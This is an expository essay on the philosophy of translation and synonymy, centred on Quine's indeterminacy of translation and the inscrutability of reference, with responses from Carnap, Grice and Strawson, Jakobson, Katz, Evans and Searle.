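The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard have looked for shared content in languages themselves. Their research programme, the Natural Semantic Metalanguage, starts from *semantic primes*, meanings that they think no one can define in simpler terms. The list now has about 65 primes, including "I", "you", "someone", "good", "know", "want", "say", "because" and "not". Wierzbicka and Goddard claim that every language has a word or other expression for each prime, and that speakers can combine the primes in the same ways in every language. They define other words by paraphrasing them in primes, so two words have the same content if they have the same paraphrase.

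Wierzbicka's definition of "X lied to Y" runs roughly as follows:

- X said something to Y.
- X knew that it was not true.
- X said it because X wanted Y to think that it was true.
- People think that it is bad if someone does this.

A linguist can compare a word in another language with this definition line by line. The anthropologist Eve Danziger reported that speakers of Mopan, a Mayan language of Belize and Guatemala, use the word *tus* for false statements even when the person making them believes them. If so, the definition of *tus* will lack the line about what X knew. This would be a success against Quine, because the linguist would have used terms shared by both vocabularies to describe how they divide up speech differently.

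Wierzbicka's definition of lying is open to counterexamples within English. If someone tries to deceive a friend by saying something true that she believes is false, she doesn't know it is false, so by this definition she has not lied. Many English speakers would disagree. When Linda Coleman and Paul Kay tested people's judgements of such stories in 1981, they found that the speaker's belief mattered more than whether the statement was false. Wierzbicka could fix the definition by replacing "knew" with "thought", so the case does not count heavily against the method.

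It is harder to show that a prime in one language matches a prime in another. Goddard studied Yankunytjatjara, an Australian language whose speakers use one verb, *kulini*, for hearing, listening and thinking. Because they use it in different grammatical constructions, he argues that it has separate meanings, including the primes "hear" and "think". This is plausible, since English speakers also use "see" both for dogs and for the point of an argument. But another linguist could say that *kulini* has a single, broader meaning for which English has no word, something like taking in and attending to. The constructions are evidence that the verb has several uses, but not that one of them means exactly "think".

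A similar dispute arose over Pirahã, a language of the Brazilian Amazon. Daniel Everett reported in 2005 that it has no words for numbers or for "all", though the primes include "one", "two" and "all". In a published comment, Wierzbicka accused him of making the language seem more exotic than it is by translating it too literally. If Wierzbicka and her supporters could always defend a prime by finding another meaning in an existing word, no language could count against the list. They aren't entirely free to do this, because they look for grammatical evidence, and Wierzbicka has dropped some of the 14 primes she proposed in 1972, including "imagine" and "become".

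Quine's shared fund consisted mostly of conspicuous things like rabbits and weather. The work on primes gives some reason to add knowing, wanting and saying, which would make translation between remote languages much easier. But the definitions cannot explain what makes two primes synonymous, because primes are assumed to be indefinable, so a translator has to recognize these matches in some other way.

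### Carnap's questions about unicorns

In *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, Carnap (1955) tried to give Quine the kind of test Quine had asked for, one based on how people speak. Carnap imagines a linguist studying the German of one man, Karl. By pointing to various animals and asking Karl whether he would call them *Hund* (dog), she can work out the word's extension for him, along with any doubtful cases in which he won't answer. Carnap argues that she can also test claims about the word's *intension*, the general condition that something must meet for Karl to be willing to apply the word to it.

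Suppose one linguist translates *Pferd* as "horse" and another as "horse or unicorn". Since there are no unicorns, both translations fit every animal that Karl, a German speaker, will ever see. But a linguist can describe or show him a picture of an animal like a horse but with a single horn in the middle of its forehead, and ask whether he would call it a *Pferd*. A "no" supports the first translation and a "yes" the second. The linguist need not pretend that such animals exist, because people often answer questions about plans, dreams and fairy tales. The same method explains why it would be wrong to translate *Einhorn* as "goblin" and *Kobold* as "unicorn", even though none of the four words applies to anything that exists.

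Carnap defines two expressions as synonymous for a speaker at a given time if they have the same intension for that speaker at that time. Applied to the Kalaba speaker who believes that fevers are visits from spirits, his method has the lexicographer ask whether the fever sentence would apply to someone who was hot and shivering if no spirit had come. Carnap says that even if Karl believes that a law of nature always joins two features, the linguist should get him to consider one without the other. If the Kalaba speaker says without hesitation that the sentence would still apply, this is good evidence that "She has a fever" is the better translation.

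In *Word and Object* Quine agreed that one can tell unicorns from goblins in roughly this way, but he pointed out that Carnap's linguist has to describe imaginary cases in the speaker's own language, so she must already have translated much of it. She also has to decide which descriptions to allow, since she would learn nothing about "unicorn" by asking whether a unicorn is a unicorn. Carnap's partial answer is that his linguist begins by pointing and later asks questions using only words she has already interpreted. But he restricts his method to properties that people can observe or define in terms of what they observe. To ask about a fever without a spirit, the lexicographer needs a translation of "spirit", and the method may not provide one.

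The Kalaba speaker may also have no ready answer. Carnap gives the example of the word *Mensch* (human being). Karl can apply it confidently to every creature he meets, but he has probably never considered whether it would apply to something halfway between a man and a lion. Carnap calls this *intensional vagueness* and says that to this extent Karl doesn't completely understand his own word. If the linguist presses him, Karl may give an answer, but it could be a new decision about how to use the word rather than evidence of what it meant before.

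Carnap's examples from science suggest that definitions are often unsettled. Early chemistry books listed many properties of water and sulphuric acid without indicating which were part of the definition. Chemists later chose the molecular formula as the definition. Carnap takes this history to show that explicit rules can make meanings more precise. It also suggests that, before the chemists chose, there may have been no answer to which statements about water were true by definition. The same may well be true of an everyday word for fever. Carnap's test seems to work well when speakers are firmly disposed to apply or withhold a word in unusual cases, and less well for words tied to a theory or a religion.

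Carnap also considers a robot that can observe objects, read descriptions and answer questions. An investigator with its full blueprint could calculate how it would apply a word, even to unicorns, without questioning it. This method would be more powerful, but it would still produce a set of responses. She would need some further reason to attribute some of them to the word's meaning and others to information the robot had stored.

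### Grice and Strawson on "means the same"

The Oxford philosophers H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson thought that Quine had asked for too much. Their *In Defense of a Dogma* (1956) replies to his attack on the distinction between analytic and other truths. They read him, with some hesitation, as denying that this distinction exists at all. If so, he must also deny the distinction between meaning the same and merely being true of the same things. Then it is senseless to say that "bachelor" means the same as "unmarried man", but that "creature with a heart" doesn't mean the same as "creature with kidneys". Grice and Strawson find this very hard to believe.

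Grice and Strawson also argue that Quine could not give up synonymy and keep meaning. If it makes sense to say that a sentence means something, it makes sense to ask "What does it mean?" One can then say that two sentences are synonymous if and only if every true answer to this question about one is also a true answer about the other. So if it is senseless to say that two sentences mean the same, it is senseless to say that a sentence means anything. Grice and Strawson use this definition only to show that rejecting synonymy has this consequence, and do not claim that it clarifies synonymy.

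The argument works against someone who thinks that synonymy is senseless. In his essay on linguistics, Quine is more cautious and leaves room for a future definition. The essay also contains the start of a reply, because his grammarian can find out which strings of sounds have a meaning without deciding which are synonymous. Grice and Strawson could answer that this shows only that a sentence means something, not what it means. But someone who asks what a sentence means usually wants a helpful paraphrase, and Quine insists in *Word and Object* that a paraphrase makes "no synonymy claim". Two people may need different paraphrases of the same sentence. If what counts as a good answer depends on who is asking, the definition will not give a single verdict on whether two sentences are synonymous.

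Grice and Strawson also question Quine's standard of explanation. He wants a strict definition of "synonymous" that doesn't use "analytic", "necessary", "self-contradictory" or any related word. They doubt that anyone could define "true" or "morally wrong" that way, and few people would call those expressions senseless. A teacher can explain such notions less formally, by contrasting two claims. Suppose a man says that his neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult theory in logic. We would not believe him, but if the child expounded the theory and answered questions about it, we would have to admit that he was right. If he says that the three-year-old is an adult, and insists that he means it literally, we do not know what he is saying. Whatever creature he showed us, we would at most learn what he had meant.

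The difference between disbelief and incomprehension could help a translator. If the Kalaba speaker is merely incredulous when someone mentions a fever without a spirit, the spirit is probably not part of what his sentence means, but if he can't make sense of the idea, the spirit may be part of the meaning. But incomprehension can also come from a belief that nobody has ever questioned. A physicist in 1850 would probably have been baffled to hear that two events can be simultaneous for one observer and not for another, yet physicists now believe it. Grice and Strawson would say that physicists changed what they meant by "simultaneous". But they also concede that in some cases, perhaps especially in science, it may be pointless to ask whether people have revised a concept or only an opinion. Talk of spirits in a remote language could easily be another such case.

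Grice and Strawson also reply to Quine's view that experience never confirms or refutes a statement in isolation, because people can always adjust other beliefs. They suggest that two statements are synonymous if, given the same assumptions about everything else, the same experiences confirm or disconfirm them to the same degree. They do not work out the proposal in detail. An obvious difficulty is that someone could assume that some bachelors are married, and then evidence that a man is a bachelor would no longer be equally good evidence that he is unmarried. Grice and Strawson would want to exclude that assumption as contradictory, but they would need the notion of analyticity again to do so.

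Grice and Strawson's best point may be about abbreviation. Quine accepts that if someone introduces a new symbol as short for an old phrase, the two are synonymous. Grice and Strawson compare him to a man who understands how two things can fit together if one was made to fit the other, but not otherwise. If people can create synonymy by agreement, it is hard to see why they couldn't also arrive at it by custom. This supports synonymy among people who share customs, but English and Kalaba speakers have no common usage from which such a custom could have grown, at least until some of them learn both languages.

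Picazo (2015), in *Four Quine's Inconsistencies*, argues that people can converse fluently only because they connect words with meanings automatically, and that this leads them to take meanings for granted. "Means the same" may therefore seem clearer to people who speak only their own language than it would to a linguist meeting a new one, which also weakens the appeal to ordinary usage here.

### Whether any language can express anything

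Translators do convey most things, and the Russian-American linguist Roman Jakobson built on this fact in *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959). He argued that speakers can convey all cognitive experience in any existing language, and that languages differ mainly in what their speakers must say, not in what they can say. Someone who translates "I hired a worker" into Russian must choose a verb form that indicates whether the hiring was completed and a noun that indicates whether the worker was a man or a woman. English speakers can include these details or leave them out. When speakers lack a word, they borrow one, invent one or describe the thing. The Chukchi of north-eastern Siberia, for example, called a screw a "rotating nail" and chalk "writing soap".

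Jakobson also objected to Whorf's way of inferring beliefs from words, pointing out that people still talk about "sunrise" though they no longer think that the sun goes round the earth. He made an exception for poetry, in which the sounds and forms of words contribute to the meaning.

The Chukchi examples show that a language can grow, which is weaker than showing that two languages already share their contents. Someone who had never seen a blackboard would not learn much about chalk from the phrase "writing soap". People had to encounter chalk and agree to use the phrase for it, which added to their conceptual scheme as well as their vocabulary. Jakobson did not think words usually have exact equivalents, even within one language. He thought translators replace whole messages, much as Quine's lexicographer works with long stretches of speech. Neither Jakobson nor Quine gives a criterion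 for when two messages are the same.

In *Effability and Translation* (1978), the American philosopher Jerrold Katz defended the stronger claim that every natural language has, for each thought, a sentence that expresses it. If so, any sentence in one language has an exact translation in every other, though the translation may be long and clumsy. Katz regarded missing words as accidental gaps in a vocabulary, not as limits on what speakers can think or say.

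Katz also rejected Quine's demand for a behavioural definition of synonymy. Linguists do not define "noun" that way. They build a theory of grammar and check its consequences against speakers' judgements, and Katz thought they should treat synonymy and ambiguity the same way. This is a reasonable answer for English, because English speakers can judge whether two English sentences mean the same thing. Only bilinguals can make such judgements between English and Kalaba, and a theorist would have to show that their judgements reflect sameness of content and not just a habit of matching the two languages conveniently.

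In *Word and Object* Quine argues that anyone translating "Neutrinos lack mass" into the language of a people without modern physics would have to invent words or stretch the use of old ones. The translator might excuse this by saying that these people lack the concepts, and Quine agrees. But he rejects the further idea that there is a neutral meaning, independent of any language, which English speakers have captured and the others have not. Katz's principle assumes such meanings, so it can't be used to establish them. A physicist could teach the subject to speakers of the other language, and they could then say that neutrinos lack mass, but by then they would share much of the physicist's scheme.

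### Comparative synonymy

Translators might not need exact sameness of meaning. Quine's suggestion of comparative synonymy would let them say that one pair of expressions is closer in meaning than another. But measuring closeness doesn't avoid the problem of fixed content, as an invented example shows.

Suppose English and Russian speakers look at a chart of coloured chips. English speakers apply "blue" to 10 of them. Russian speakers apply *siniy*, a word for darker blues, to 5 of these 10, and English speakers apply "navy" to 3 of those 5. A simple measure of closeness divides the number of chips that both words cover by the number that at least one of them covers. By this measure, *siniy* is closer to "navy" (3/5, or 0.60) than to "blue" (5/10, or 0.50).

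The chart-maker now prints a new edition. She wants to show the range of colours that are *siniy* but not navy in more detail, so she covers it with 4 chips instead of 2 and leaves the rest of the chart unchanged.

| | First chart | New chart |
|---|---|---|
| Chips called "blue" | 10 | 12 |
| Chips called *siniy* | 5 | 7 |
| Chips called "navy" | 3 | 3 |
| "Blue" and *siniy* | 5/10 = 0.50 | 7/12 = 0.58 |
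| "Navy" and *siniy* | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/7 = 0.43 |

Now *siniy* is closer to "blue". The result has reversed because someone divided part of the chart more finely, even though nobody has changed how they use any of the three words.

A translator can sometimes rank two candidate words without settling how to space the chips on the chart. Everything navy is *siniy* and everything *siniy* is blue, so "navy" is closer to *siniy* than to "blue" under any spacing, as long as the chart has some blue chips that are not *siniy*. But both groups of speakers must still sort the same chips, and when one word's range does not fit inside another's, the ranking often depends on the spacing.

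The measure also compares only extensions, so "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" would score a perfect 1.00. To distinguish them, a linguist would have to include possible animals as well as actual ones, as Carnap proposed, and then decide how many possible animals of each sort to count.

One kind of chart is well justified for colour. Because most people have much the same colour vision, colour scientists can space the chips so that neighbouring ones look equally different to most people. The resulting grid gives the measure the common standard that fixed content was supposed to provide. In other areas, the choice of grid is disputed. Anthropologists have long compared kinship words by plotting them on a chart of genealogical positions, such as mother's brother and father's sister's son. In 1984, the anthropologist David Schneider objected that this chart assumes a European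 idea of kinship, based on birth and marriage, which the people under study may not share.

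## Radical translation and the indeterminacy of meaning

Comparing what two words cover requires a common grid, and a grid for kinship or illness may already favour one people's way of dividing things up. In chapter 2 of *Word and Object*, Quine looks for a shared basis for comparison that assumes as little as possible about how anyone divides up the world, and settles on what reaches a speaker's senses, such as patterns of light on the eye. He asks how much of an unknown language a linguist could translate if she knew how its speakers would respond to every such stimulation. He concludes that she could translate some sentences, but that for the rest she could write conflicting translation manuals that fit all the facts equally well, and that nothing would make any one of them correct. This is his thesis of the *indeterminacy of translation*.

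The linguist's task is *radical translation*, the translation of a language from its speakers' observable behaviour alone. Translators of Frisian into English can rely on related words, and translators of Hungarian can rely on equivalences that developed within a shared culture. This linguist has neither of these aids, nor a dictionary or interpreter. Quine admits that real linguists rarely start from so little, because they can usually find a chain of interpreters.

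### Asking "Gavagai?"

A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist tentatively translates the whole remark as "Rabbit", meaning "There's a rabbit". She has to ask questions to test this guess. Suppose the language has three short sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". A speaker volunteers only one at a time, so if she only listened, she would never find out that he would also have accepted "Animal" whenever he said "Rabbit".

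The linguist therefore says "Gavagai?" in various situations and notes whether the speaker agrees. She also has to work out what counts as agreeing, since a nod may mean no. In Quine's story, speakers answer her with "Evet" or "Yok". She repeats a speaker's own remarks back to him, and if he mostly answers "Evet", then "Evet" probably means "yes".

The *stimulus meaning* of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, has two parts. The affirmative part is the class of all stimulations that would prompt him to assent to the sentence, and the negative part is the class that would prompt him to dissent. A stimulation lasts at most a few seconds, or whatever limit the linguist sets. It prompts assent only if it could change the speaker's answer from no to yes. If he would agree all day that someone is away tracking a giraffe, whatever he is looking at, then what he sees does not prompt his assent.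 Quine defines stimulus meaning in terms of stimulations rather than rabbits because a good fake rabbit would also prompt assent, and a real one in bad light might not.

Even "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" will not match perfectly. If a local fly tends to accompany rabbits, speakers who see it above moving grass may say yes to "Gavagai?" when the linguist would not say yes to "Rabbit?". Another speaker may say no in plain sight of a rabbit's ears because he thinks the linguist is asking whether he can get a shot at it. A sensible linguist ignores such mismatches, but the fly raises the same difficulty as the Kalaba speaker who thought fevers were visits from spirits. It is unclear whether knowledge about the fly is part of what "Gavagai" means or just something these people know about rabbits.

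Quine now answers that there is no difference. We can say that people learned about the fly and drew conclusions from it, or that they changed the meaning of their sentence when they learned about it. As with the fever, a complete history of the speakers would not settle the matter. He writes that speakers' dispositions to say yes or no contain knowledge of the world "in a solution which there is no precipitating".

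Some sentences depend much less than others on what a speaker already knows. Almost everyone looking at the same thing will give the same answer to "Red?", and most will agree about "Rabbit?". But people who glimpse a man's face will answer "Bachelor?" differently depending on whether they know him. Quine calls a sentence more *observational* the more closely its stimulus meanings agree from speaker to speaker. For highly observational sentences, he thinks stimulus meaning is a reasonable stand-in for meaning.

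### What the linguist can establish

By asking such questions, the linguist can do four things:

- translate observation sentences, with only the uncertainty that any scientist faces
- translate "not", "and" and "or"
- identify sentences that speakers would accept, or reject, after any stimulation at all
- find out whether two sentences have the same stimulus meaning for a given speaker, even if she doesn't know what they are about.

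Logical words can be translated because they have a simple effect on assent. If adding an expression turns every short sentence a speaker accepts into one he rejects, and every one he rejects into one he accepts, it means "not". If he accepts a compound just when he accepts each of its parts, the expression joining them means "and". By these criteria, a linguist who reports that a people accept sentences of the form "*p* and not *p*" has mistranslated them. Quine gives the similar case of a Spaniard who says "*No hay nada*" (there is nothing). A sensible translator treats *no* and *nada* as two halves of one negation rather than accusing the speaker of botching a double negative.

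The other two results are weaker than they look. A visiting Martian could discover that each English speaker gives the same answers to "Bachelor?" and "Unmarried man?", but matching answers don't establish synonymy. An explorer's answers for two mountain names would also match once he discovered that they named one mountain seen from different sides. Similarly, widespread assent doesn't show that a sentence is true by virtue of its meaning, since nearly everyone would accept "There have been black dogs" after any stimulation, just as they would accept "No bachelor is married".

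### Analytical hypotheses

These methods leave most of the language untranslated, including nearly everything people say about the past, their neighbours or the gods. To translate the rest, the linguist works as the Kalaba lexicographer did, matching short recurring pieces of speech with English words and constructions in a way that fits what she has already established. Quine now calls these matches *analytical hypotheses*. Together they form a dictionary and grammar that give every sentence in the language an English translation.

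Almost none of these translations can be checked independently. The linguist can test her hypotheses on sentences about visible rabbits, but she has no similar test for a sentence about the afterlife. Suppose that everyone in the village unshakably accepts a sentence that her hypotheses translate as "All rabbits are men reincarnate". Quine thinks she should accept this translation only if avoiding it would require much more complicated hypotheses, because the stranger the beliefs she attributes to people, the more she should suspect her translation.

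The linguist could also live in the village and learn the language as a child would. Once bilingual, she could translate sentences like "Bachelor" by noticing when she would assent to the sentence in each language. She would still need analytical hypotheses for more theoretical sentences, though they would seem to her like obvious analogies.

### Rabbits, rabbit stages and rabbit parts

Even if "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" match perfectly as whole sentences, the linguist still doesn't know what the word *gavagai* is true of. It may be true of rabbits, of *rabbit stages* (brief slices of a rabbit's life), or of *undetached rabbit parts*, such as an ear still on its rabbit. Whenever one of these is in view, so are the others, and pointing at one is pointing at all three. Quine calls this the *inscrutability of reference*.

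Before the linguist can go on to ask "Is this the same gavagai as that?" or "How many gavagais are there?", she needs to translate "the same" and the number words, and those translations are also analytical hypotheses. Quine's argument can be illustrated with an invented expression, *plim*, which she takes to mean "is the same as". She points to a rabbit in the morning and to the same animal at noon, and asks whether the one *plim* the other. The speaker says yes. Since a morning stage is not the same thing as a noon stage, she concludes that gavagais are rabbits. Her rival translates *plim* as "belongs to the same animal as", gets the same answer, and still believes that gavagais are stages or parts.

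| What happens | If *gavagai* means "rabbit" | If it means "rabbit stage" | If it means "rabbit part" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She points at one animal twice and asks about *plim*. The answer is yes. | This is the same rabbit as that. | This is a stage of the same animal as that. | This is a part of the same animal as that. |
| She points at two animals and asks about *plim*. The answer is no. | This is not the same rabbit as that. | This is not a stage of the same animal as that. | This is not a part of the same animal as that. |
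| She asks for a count of one animal. The answer is "one". | There is one rabbit here. | There are stages of one rabbit here. | There are parts of one rabbit here. |

The translations in each column make the speaker's answers true. If a new answer conflicts with "rabbit stage", the rival translator can change the translation of another expression, perhaps a plural ending or "another".

In practice every linguist would choose "rabbit", on the principle that people use short words for conspicuous whole things. Quine accepts this principle as a guide, but not as a law about how people speak. Picazo thinks Quine himself relies on it too heavily. Quine says the linguist's expectation of finding a brief expression for "Rabbit" counts "overwhelmingly", and Picazo objects that the speakers might have only separate sentences for big male rabbits, grey baby rabbits and so on. That could happen, but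 the linguist would find out by asking more questions, just as she could find out that a language has no short sentence for "Red". Picazo's case shows that her first guess may be wrong, but even if it were right, she would still have to choose between rabbits and their stages.

Quine never produces two complete translation manuals for one language, because, he explains, each would take years of work. He infers that rival manuals exist from how little the evidence covers. The table can't replace two complete manuals, since it has only a few rows and a real language would need thousands. For the reference of terms, however, a general method produces rival manuals for a language of any size.

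### A small model

In a simple example, the world contains only a white rabbit, a brown rabbit and a dog, and the language has only three names and one predicate, *gavagai*. On the ordinary interpretation, "Ama" refers to the white rabbit, "Bela" to the brown rabbit and "Cori" to the dog, and *gavagai* is true of the two rabbits.

We now replace each object with another. The brown rabbit replaces the white one, the dog replaces the brown rabbit, and the white rabbit replaces the dog. Every name and the predicate change accordingly.

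| | Ordinary interpretation | After the reassignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Ama" names | the white rabbit | the brown rabbit |
| "Bela" names | the brown rabbit | the dog |
| "Cori" names | the dog | the white rabbit |
| *gavagai* is true of | the white rabbit and the brown rabbit | the brown rabbit and the dog |
| "Ama is gavagai" | true | true |
| "Bela is gavagai" | true | true |
| "Cori is gavagai" | false | false |

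No sentence of the language changes its truth value. If *f*(*x*) is the object that replaces *x*, then a name that referred to *x* now refers to *f*(*x*), and the predicate is true of *f*(*x*) exactly when it used to be true of *x*, so each simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" keep theirs because they depend only on the truth of their parts. "Everything is gavagai" and "Something is gavagai" also keep their truth values, because each of the three objects replaces exactly one of the three. "Ama is Bela" does too, because two different objects never get the same replacement.

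Pointing does not reveal the reassignment, because "that" is also a word, and the reassignment makes it refer to the replacement for whatever the speaker points at. If he points at the white rabbit and says "That is gavagai", he can still be interpreted as talking about the brown one. Under either interpretation, he will say the sentence in front of rabbits and withhold it in front of the dog.

Quine (1990), in *Pursuit of Truth*, calls such a reassignment a *proxy function* and applies it to everything there is. One of his functions replaces each body with its cosmic complement, the universe except that body. "Rabbit" is then true of every universe-minus-a-rabbit. If we reinterpret the other predicates to match, all our sentences stay true or false as before, and we say them on the same occasions. He concludes that objects matter to a theory only as "neutral nodes" in its structure.

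### Whole sentences

In the model, the changes inside each sentence cancel out. Quine came to regard this result about reference as "trivial and indisputable". He noted that *gavagai* had become the standard example of the indeterminacy of translation, which it does not illustrate, because "Gavagai" is an observation sentence and has a good translation as a whole. The indeterminacy of translation is the stronger claim that two manuals could fit all the same behaviour and still give some sentences translations that are not interchangeable in English. One translation might even be true and the other false. The manuals would compensate by translating other whole sentences differently too.

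The claim is much harder to illustrate. Quine mentions a plausible artificial case that Edwin Levy built from measurement in unusual geometries. Two theories from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré give a rough idea of how such a case might work. In one, space is infinite and solid bodies keep their size when they move. In the other, space is a finite sphere, and everything in it, including measuring rods, shrinks as it moves away from the centre. No observation could distinguish the two theories. If a people had a developed physics of their own, one manual might translate a sentence of theirs as "The stick stays the same length wherever we carry it", and another as "The stick shrinks along with everything around it". Each translator would need to adjust the translations of many other sentences about size and distance. An English speaker who accepted one of these translations would reject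 the other.

G. J. Massey proposed a translation manual that swaps "and" with "or", "all" with "some", and affirming with denying, so that it conflicts with the usual manual on every sentence. Quine found it less convincing because the translator has to treat the remarks people volunteer as denials. The stronger thesis therefore rests on a general argument and a few contrived examples, whereas the thesis about reference has something close to a proof.

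### Is this more than a lack of evidence?

Quine says that with an analytical hypothesis there isn't even "an objective matter to be right or wrong about". This differs from saying that linguists cannot find out which hypothesis is right. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* explains the difference. Suppose two incompatible accounts both fit all possible evidence. The choice between them is merely *underdetermined* if some fact makes one true and the other false, and *indeterminate* if there is no such fact. Quine thinks choices between theories in natural science are underdetermined and choices between translation manuals are indeterminate.

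In *Quine's Empirical Assumptions* (1968), Chomsky argued that every interesting hypothesis goes beyond the data, so rival hypotheses will always fit the same data. Physicists do not conclude from this that there are no facts for their theories to get right, and Chomsky saw no good reason to conclude it about theories of what someone's sentences mean.

Part of Quine's answer is that physicists always work within some theory and can call a sentence true or false according to that theory. But we ask what a foreigner's remark means without first adopting a translation manual, and two equally good manuals may give opposite answers. His main answer, which he repeats in his late book, is that the indeterminacy of translation is additional to the uncertainty in physics. Even if we settled on one physical theory and treated it as the truth about the world, the rival manuals would still be equally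 good.

This reply works only if none of the physical facts could favour one manual. It is hard to see how Quine could know that in advance, especially since he holds that we test our beliefs together, not one at a time, so a belief that seems remote from physics may turn out to be connected with it. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* argues that to identify the choices no physical discovery could settle, Quine would have to bring back the distinction he rejected between truths that rest on meaning and truths that rest on fact. This is a serious problem for him, and it leaves Chomsky's objection standing unless he can show that only facts about behaviour matter to meaning.

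### The reply to Whorf and Cassirer

In his earlier essay, Quine used Cassirer and Whorf against people who believe in synonymy between remote languages. In section 16 of *Word and Object*, he criticizes Cassirer and Whorf as well. He writes that people often claim that deep differences between languages bring ultimate differences in how people think or look upon the world, and a footnote names Cassirer and Whorf among them. He replies that such cases generally involve "indeterminacy of correlation". As sentences get further from what speakers can observe, and languages get further from our own, it makes less and less sense to call one translation good and another bad.

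Whorf's Hopi example shows why indeterminacy is a problem for him. He translates a Hopi sentence as "They left after the tenth day" and takes it as evidence that Hopi speakers do not think of days as a collection. Suppose that another translation manual renders it as "They stayed ten days", makes compensating changes elsewhere and fits everything Hopi speakers are disposed to say. Hopi speakers think of days differently from Europeans if the first manual is correct, but may not if the second is. If neither is correct, no fact about the language determines whether they conceive of time differently.

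Someone who says that the Hopi and English sentences are synonymous needs a fact that makes "They stayed ten days" the right translation, and Whorf needs one that makes it wrong. Both assume that some fact settles whether the translation is right. The claim that Hopi and English speakers conceive the world differently is therefore no safer than the claim that they mean the same thing, and it cannot explain why synonymy fails.

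Quine applies the same reasoning to speakers of our own language. We normally assume that a neighbour who speaks English means by each word what we mean by it. With enough ingenuity, we could instead write a perverse translation manual that fits everything he would ever say, yet credits him with beliefs nobody has imagined. We wouldn't conclude that he lived in a different world. Quine suggests that foreigners may seem unfathomable because we have missed the best translation, or just like us because we have read our own ways of thinking into what they say. He doubts that it "even makes sense to ask" how much of a translator's success comes from a real likeness of outlook. He later added that in some languages any translation of "there is" may be too forced to accept. Crediting the speakers with beliefs about which things exist would then be an unwarranted projection of our own habits.

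This argument does not apply to every difference between speakers. Certain islanders are said to speak of pelicans as their half-brothers, and they have a short sentence that they accept in the presence of either a pelican or a half-brother. English has no such sentence. Quine calls this a genuine cultural contrast, because a linguist can establish it by asking for assent, without any analytical hypotheses. He says the same of differences between colour words. He also allows that experimenters can find out which stimulations an animal or a person treats as alike by training them to respond. So Whorf could still be right about differences that show up in what people sort together, remember or accept at sight, but the Hopi picture of time he described is not a difference of that kind.

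### Whether Quine changed his mind

In 1960, Quine keeps two of the three claims in his earlier passage. He still holds the inseparability claim, writing that "conceptualization on any considerable scale is inseparable from language", and the example of the rabbit and the fly gives him a better argument for it. He does allow a wholesale separation, in which we study the cues people get from their surroundings, subtract these from their whole view of the world, and treat the rest as their own contribution. But we can't do this sentence by sentence, as a translator would need to. He also still rejects the fixed-content assumption, and his doubts now extend beyond radically different languages, in principle even to two speakers of English.

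Quine can't keep his claim, at least as he stated it, that basic differences between languages go, as likely as not, with differences in how speakers divide up the world. According to *Word and Object*, there is often no fact that could make this claim true or false. One could save it by restricting it to contrasts like the one about pelicans, but Quine's list in the earlier passage included time, space, forces and spirits, and few sentences about those are observational. He seems to have changed his mind. In the essay, he thought the trouble with synonymy was that content might vary from one people to another, but by the time of the book he thought there was no content, apart from stimulus meaning, that could vary or stay the same.

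The role of the shared fund changes too. Quine earlier thought that anyone is likely to see a rabbit first as one whole thing, and studies of how infants pick out objects could support him. But someone who notices whole rabbits may still use a word that is true of rabbit stages. On Quine's 1960 view, facts about what people notice help explain why linguists choose the translation "rabbit", but they do not make it correct.

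### Evans on how words combine

In *Identity and Predication* (1975), the British philosopher Gareth Evans argued that linguists have more evidence about reference than Quine supposed, and that they should look for it in how predicates combine. Suppose, to adapt his argument, that speakers use *pallu* for white things. They accept "pallu gavagai" in front of a white rabbit but reject it in front of a brown rabbit with one white foot. If *gavagai* were true of rabbit parts, "pallu gavagai" ought to be true of the foot, and they should accept it. If *gavagai* is true of whole rabbits, they reject it because the rabbit is brown.

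A defender of the "rabbit part" translation could translate *pallu* as "part of a white animal". This works for rabbits but not for white huts or white stones, which speakers also call *pallu*. "Part of a white thing" would cover these cases, but the white foot is itself a white thing, so the original problem returns. The translator ends up giving *pallu* different meanings with different nouns, and can no longer explain how speakers understand combinations they have never heard.

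Quine later described the same kind of evidence. For "blue pebble" to apply, the blue has to cover the pebble, not just appear somewhere in the same scene. A linguist can observe when speakers insist on this, so Evans's evidence is available even by Quine's standards. I think this evidence makes "rabbit parts" a much worse translation than Quine suggested.

Proxy functions escape the argument, however, because they change every predicate together. If *gavagai* is true of the complements of rabbits and *pallu* of the complements of white things, "pallu gavagai" is true of the complements of white rabbits, and every other combination works too. Evans could still object that the complements are unnecessary, because speakers learn the word by noticing rabbits and mentioning the rest of the universe explains nothing more about what they do. Quine regards such simplicity as a convenience for the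 linguist. But he accepts simplicity as a guide to truth in physics, so he needs to explain why he doesn't accept it as one in linguistics.

### Searle and the case against behaviourism

The American philosopher John Searle argued against Quine from his own case in *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987). If Quine is right, there is no fact about whether Searle means rabbit or rabbit stage when he says "rabbit". Searle replies that he knows he means rabbit, so Quine's conclusion is false. He therefore rejects Quine's premise that meaning is nothing more than dispositions to behave.

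Quine accepts that his thesis follows from his behaviourism but denies that it is absurd. In our own language, he says, we can take our words at face value and say that "rabbit" denotes rabbits, "whatever they are". Part of what Searle knows is that "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" are not interchangeable in English. Every proxy function preserves that difference, so "Rabbits are not rabbit stages" stays true however we reassign the objects. Searle would surely answer that he also knows which things he is thinking about. Many people will find that more certain than any theory about how words get their meaning.

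Quine had already considered a similar appeal to bilinguals, who seem to know which sentences of their two languages match. He granted that each bilingual has a private system of matches in the nervous system. But another bilingual might match the sentences differently while speaking each language in the same way, and Quine saw nothing that would make one of them right. On Searle's view, what each of them means by the sentences would make one of them right.

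In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine argues that linguists have no choice but to be behaviourists. Each of us learned our language by watching what other people said in situations we could both observe, and by having them correct us, so he concludes that linguistic meaning contains nothing beyond what others can gather from behaviour. This does not follow, because children may have only behaviour to learn from and still bring something of their own to it. If all children are built to take a new word as a name for a whole object, they could all end up meaning rabbit, even though what they heard would also have fitted rabbit stages. Quine replies that communication doesn't require people to be alike inside, and compares speakers to bushes trimmed to the same outward shape with quite different twigs and branches underneath. That may be so, but whether people's brains are in fact alike is a scientific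 question.

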